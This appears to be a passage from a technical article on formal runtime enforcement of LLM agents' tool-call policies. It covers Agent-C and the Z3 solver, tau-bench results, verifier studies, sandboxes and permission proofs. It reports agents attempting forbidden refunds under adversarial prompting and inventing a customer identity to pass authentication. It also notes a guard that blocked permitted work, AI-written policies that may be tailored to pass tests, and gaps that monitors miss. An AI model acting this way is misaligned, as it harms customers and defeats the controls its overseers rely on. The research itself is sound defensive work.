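The first line names the restricted action, and `True` applies the rule to every order. The second line names the action that must come before it. The third line requires that this lookup succeeded and returned the customer who owns the order. Agent-C reads the owner from the shop's database, because the conversation may not contain it.

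Agent-C translates the rule into first-order logic. If the agent opens order $o$ at step $t$, it must have found the owner at some earlier step $t'$:

$$\forall t:\ \mathrm{open}(t,o) \Rightarrow \exists t' < t:\ \mathrm{find}(t') = \mathrm{owner}(o)$$

The software also keeps a trace, which lists every tool call with its inputs, its output and the database values that Agent-C read just before it. In one τ-bench task, a customer named Sofia Li wants to return a camera from order W8855135. The check could proceed as follows:

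1. The model proposes to open the order. Agent-C looks up the owner and provisionally adds the call to the trace, which is otherwise empty.
2. Agent-C asks Z3, an automatic solver, whether any continuation of this trace could satisfy the rule. None can, because a later lookup would not come before the first step.
3. Agent-C discards the call, and the model generates again. This time it asks Sofia for her email address and looks her up. The lookup passes the check and runs, and Agent-C records its output.
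4. The model proposes to open the order again. The trace now contains a successful lookup of the owner, so the call runs.

Agent-C runs a proposed call only if Z3 finds that $\tau \land \Psi$ is satisfiable, where $\tau$ is the trace including that call and $\Psi$ is the specification. Requiring every possible continuation to comply would block nearly every call, because the agent could always break a rule later.

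Rules about future actions, such as "after opening a file, close it", have little effect until the agent tries to finish. If the file is still open at that point, Agent-C ends the run in an error state. It can report the missing action but can't make the model take it.

The model has a limited number of attempts at each step. If all of them fail, Agent-C takes no real action and adds an error message to the prompt for the next step. A call also fails if Z3 can't reach an answer within its two-minute limit.

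Kamath and colleagues prove that every tool call Agent-C releases keeps the trace compliant. As with verified programs, the guarantee doesn't depend on how reliable the model is.

### Open-weight and closed models

With an open-weight model, Agent-C controls generation directly. It uses a grammar to divide each tool call into a function name and arguments. If an argument has the wrong type, Agent-C deletes only that argument and lets the model write another. If the finished call breaks a temporal rule, Agent-C goes back to the function name. The rest of the conversation stays in memory, so the model doesn't have to process it again.

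Companies that sell access to closed models usually don't reveal the probabilities of all possible tokens. For these models, Agent-C waits for a complete call, checks it, and resends the whole prompt if the check fails. Both versions give the same guarantee because a call runs only after it passes the solver.

The second version, repeated prompting, is less efficient. Kamath and colleagues ran both versions on the shop's tasks with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Repeated prompting wasted an average of 257 tokens on rejected text each time Agent-C generated a response, compared with 18 for going back within a call. It also led to fewer tasks being completed in compliance with the rules, 36.5% compared with 42.1%.

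### Results on τ-bench

Without enforcement, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with the policy in 77.4% of tasks and GPT-5 in 83.7%. With Agent-C, both complied in 100%. These averages combine 165 ordinary tasks with 34 that the researchers designed to tempt the agent into a violation. The table shows only the ordinary tasks. A task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the policy:

| Model and setting | Complied without Agent-C | Completed without Agent-C | Completed with Agent-C |
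|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

(The paper's overall completion figures are five to six points higher than an average over these tasks would give. They rise from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5.)

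The adversarial tasks produced more violations. Claude complied with the rules in only 4 of the 17 shop tasks, and in 5 it carried out the harmful action the customer wanted. In one task, a customer demanded a PayPal refund for a credit card purchase. Claude attempted the refund even though its prompt contained the rule against it. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the customer to a human. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may break fewer rules without enforcement.

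The theorem predicts the 100% compliance, so this result mainly confirms that the software works as designed. The completion rates are more informative, because an agent that refused every request would also comply. Claude broke the airline's policy in 30% of ordinary tasks, but enforcement raised its completion rate by only 1.5 points. If the other runs were unaffected, Agent-C turned about one violating run in twenty into a compliant success. For Claude in the shop, the same calculation gives more than half of violating runs. Stopping a violation therefore doesn't ensure that the agent will complete the task acceptably.

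Kamath and colleagues compared Agent-C with two other systems, but only on three Qwen3 models. AgentSpec lets developers write rules that trigger when an agent takes a particular action. DynaGuard is a language model that reads the policy in English and judges each action. The table shows ordinary tasks with Qwen3-32B, the largest of the three:

| System | Complied, shop | Completed, shop | Complied, airline | Completed, airline |
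|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |

DynaGuard raised compliance in the shop but cut completed tasks by more than half, which suggests that it also blocked many permitted actions. It still let an agent try to open Sofia Li's order before authenticating her. According to Kamath and colleagues, AgentSpec's language can't refer to the data behind the tools. AgentSpec failed to enforce some restrictions on cancelling flights, but it completed slightly more airline tasks than Agent-C with this model.

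AgentSpec did better in its developers' own tests, where it prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents, according to Dantas and colleagues. Agent-C also slows agents down. With Qwen3-32B, ordinary tasks took an average of 480 seconds, compared with 333 without enforcement.

### When blocking violations rarely leads to safe success

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) used the same benchmark and reported far worse results. Its agents ran on two fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. A verifier checked each proposed action, and if it rejected one, the agent received the reason and could try again. The verifier was the same language model as the agent, with a different prompt.

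A separate audit then divided completed tasks into those with and without a policy violation. "Safe" in this table means that the agent completed the task without one:

| Model and setting | Completed, no verifier | Safe, no verifier | Completed, verifier with policy | Safe, verifier with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
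| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

In a study by Sah and colleagues, a verifier intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, but the safe completion rate stayed below 5% in most settings. The best rate was 5.3%, with a verifier that had no explicit copy of the policy. Verification also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, an increase the study calls the "verifier tax".

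Safe completion was below 3% even without a verifier, and adding one barely changed overall completion, so the results don't show that enforcement stopped the agents from completing their tasks. In this experiment, the verifier failed to make weak agents safe, and it was expensive.

The 94% figure also can't be the share of all audited violations that the verifier with the policy prevented. The figure comes from GPT-OSS in the shop, where the audit found invented or unsupported identifiers in 93.7% of conversations across all the agent designs. The verifier intervened in at most 157 of its 345 conversations, so it must have missed many violations.

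### Why the two studies differ

The experiments differed in several ways at once:

| | Agent-C | *The Verifier Tax* |
|---|---|---|
| Agent models | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Qwen3 with 8 to 32 billion parameters | GPT-OSS-20B, GLM-4-9B |
| Simulated customer | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen2.5 7B |
| Checker | Solver with a full record of tool calls | Prompted language model |
| When attempts run out | No real action | The last proposal runs |

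Model strength explains part of the gap, but probably not most of it. Qwen3-8B is about the size of GLM-4-9B, and with Agent-C it completed 42.1% of the shop's tasks while following the policy.

The feedback also differed. Sah and colleagues gave their agents a written reason for each rejection, but the verifier was sometimes wrong. It could misclassify a permitted authentication lookup as an action that changes data and block the step the agent needed to comply. Agent-C's solver doesn't make that error if the rules and data are correct. When an agent in Sah and colleagues' study failed three times in a row, it received the same reason each time, so more attempts would probably not have helped. Letting the last proposal run had little effect because only 28 conversations reached that point.

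Turn limits seem to matter only for GLM-4-9B. It could take 30 turns, and its airline completion rate without a verifier would have been 17.3% instead of 28.7% if the researchers had stopped it at 15. GPT-OSS had a limit of 15 turns. In a separate test in the shop, its completion rate rose from 3.2% with 15 turns to 5.2% with 30, then stayed there up to 80. But its rate in the main experiment was about 21% with 15 turns. Chance variation in the simulated customer is unlikely to explain such a large difference, so the separate test is weak evidence.

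The definition of a violation may matter more than any of these. In one conversation, the simulated customer hesitated to share identifying information. The agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, the test environment accepted it, and the agent completed the task. The audit counted this as a violation because the customer never supplied that identity. Agent-C's authentication rule requires a successful lookup that matches the order, but it doesn't require the customer to have supplied the email address, so an invented address that happened to match would pass.

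Sah and colleagues propose that software reject any identifier that hasn't appeared earlier in the conversation or in a tool's output. Agent-C could probably enforce such a rule if its trace included the customer's messages. A direct comparison would need to use the same models, simulated customer and audit for both systems.

Dantas and colleagues, who reviewed 38 studies of agent safety, call the verifier tax the field's most consequential finding but note that it comes from a single study. They consider runtime monitoring the most mature form of enforcement, although its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. They graded the certainty of the field's nine main claims, giving seven the lowest grade, "Very Low", and none the highest. A repeated search in September 2026 found ten relevant studies that the review had missed.

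### What the check leaves out

Agent-C checks only tool calls, so its guarantee doesn't cover anything else an agent does. An agent that can't issue a forbidden refund can still promise one in its reply to the customer. If one of its tools runs arbitrary programs, a single permitted call can have many effects that never appear in the trace. Permitted actions can also combine to produce an outcome the policy was meant to prevent.

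Engineers can reduce this problem by monitoring at a lower level. *Tether* (2026) combines a verified policy engine with a sandbox, an isolated environment where it tracks processes, files and network calls. NVIDIA's *OpenShell* controls access to files and networks through the operating system's kernel. These controls stay in place when an agent runs code it has written or starts another program. OpenShell also keeps passwords and access keys outside the agent's environment.

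The check also depends on accurate information. Agent-C assumes that no other process changes the tools' data. If an employee transfers an order to another account between the check and the action, the agent can act on outdated ownership information. Kamath and colleagues also added a tool that records the customer's approval for actions that need it. The agent calls this tool itself, so a recorded approval does not prove that the customer gave one.

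*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) measured how outdated information affects edits to program files. Suppose an agent decides to replace lines 40 to 52, but somebody adds a line near the top before the edit runs. The edit then overwrites the wrong lines and reports success. In tests where lines had shifted by one, edits by line number corrupted 99.1% of files without any error message. Edits that quoted the exact text to replace never silently corrupted a file, because they failed when the text didn't match. A rule that checks only whether the agent may edit the file would allow both kinds of edit.

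Althoubi also tested a checker for shell commands. It caught 95.8% of invalid commands but flagged 10.0% of valid ones. It doesn't check whether a valid command is the right one, and it is meant to catch honest mistakes by the agent, not attempts to evade it.

### Translating a policy into rules

A solver enforces the formal rule even when it differs from the written policy. If a translator leaves out the condition that the order must belong to the authenticated customer, the agent can authenticate Anna and open Sofia's order, and every check will pass.

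A translation can also be too strict. τ-bench's policy accepts either an email address or a name and postcode, but the example rule accepts only an email lookup. If it were the only rule enforced, it would block customers who identify themselves by name and postcode. Combining rules can have a similar effect. An engineer who wants to require authentication, then confirmation, then a refund might write "confirm before refunding" and "authenticate before confirming". Together, these rules also forbid any confirmation without authentication, even when no refund follows.

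Dantas and colleagues consider translation the main bottleneck for formal methods in agents. They cite Planetarium, a benchmark in which models turn descriptions of planning problems into a formal planning language. GPT-4o wrote valid syntax 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of its translations had the right meaning. The best fine-tuned model reached 34.2%. These figures don't directly measure how well models translate access rules, and GPT-4o is now old.

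A small test by Kamath and colleagues was more encouraging. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the shop's policy into Agent-C rules, which the researchers then used with Qwen3-8B. The agent complied in every ordinary task and completed 42.1% of them, the same results as with the hand-written rules. Claude's rules differed from the hand-written ones and tended to add redundant checks. The test covered only one policy, written for a benchmark, so it doesn't show how models would handle a vague or contradictory one.

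### What a proof about permissions establishes

Some companies also use solvers to check the rules themselves before an agent starts work. The question is usually whether a policy stays within a boundary that a person has set. For a request $r$, let $P(r)$ mean that the policy allows it and $B(r)$ that it falls within the boundary. The solver tries to prove

$$\text{for all } r:\quad P(r) \Rightarrow B(r)$$

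by searching for a request that the policy allows and the boundary forbids. If no such request exists, the policy stays within the boundary.

Suppose the boundary lets a customer-service agent read anything under `/orders` but change nothing. The agent needs information about returns, so someone proposes allowing all requests to `/orders/returns`. The solver finds a counterexample, a request that creates a new return. After the engineer limits the permission to reading, the proof succeeds.

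NVIDIA says its policy prover either establishes that the modelled permissions stay within the boundary or identifies a specific action that exceeds it. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) explains how to use Z3 for such checks and points to earlier proofs about access policies at Amazon's cloud business, AWS. AWS now offers a service that uses automated reasoning to block tool calls that break a company's rules, according to *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026).

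These proofs are also useful when AI writes the policies. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026), which introduces a similar prover, warns that an agent may tailor a policy to pass the existing tests even though it is wrong for other inputs.

Like the proofs about specifications in the first section, this proof covers the policy and not the model. But OpenShell enforces the policy outside the agent and denies access by default. If that enforcement works and covers every request, only requests within the boundary get through, whatever the model outputs.

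The proof can still succeed when the agent has more access than anyone intended, either because the boundary is too wide or because the description of the permissions omits something that a service allows. The proof also doesn't show that the agent will use its access well. In the example, the agent is allowed to read any order, including one that belongs to a customer it hasn't authenticated.

Preventing that requires a rule about earlier actions, which a policy that judges each request separately can't express. Raman (2026) explains in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* that NVIDIA is adopting the policy language Cedar partly because an algorithm can always decide how two Cedar policies compare. Support for temporal policies is planned.
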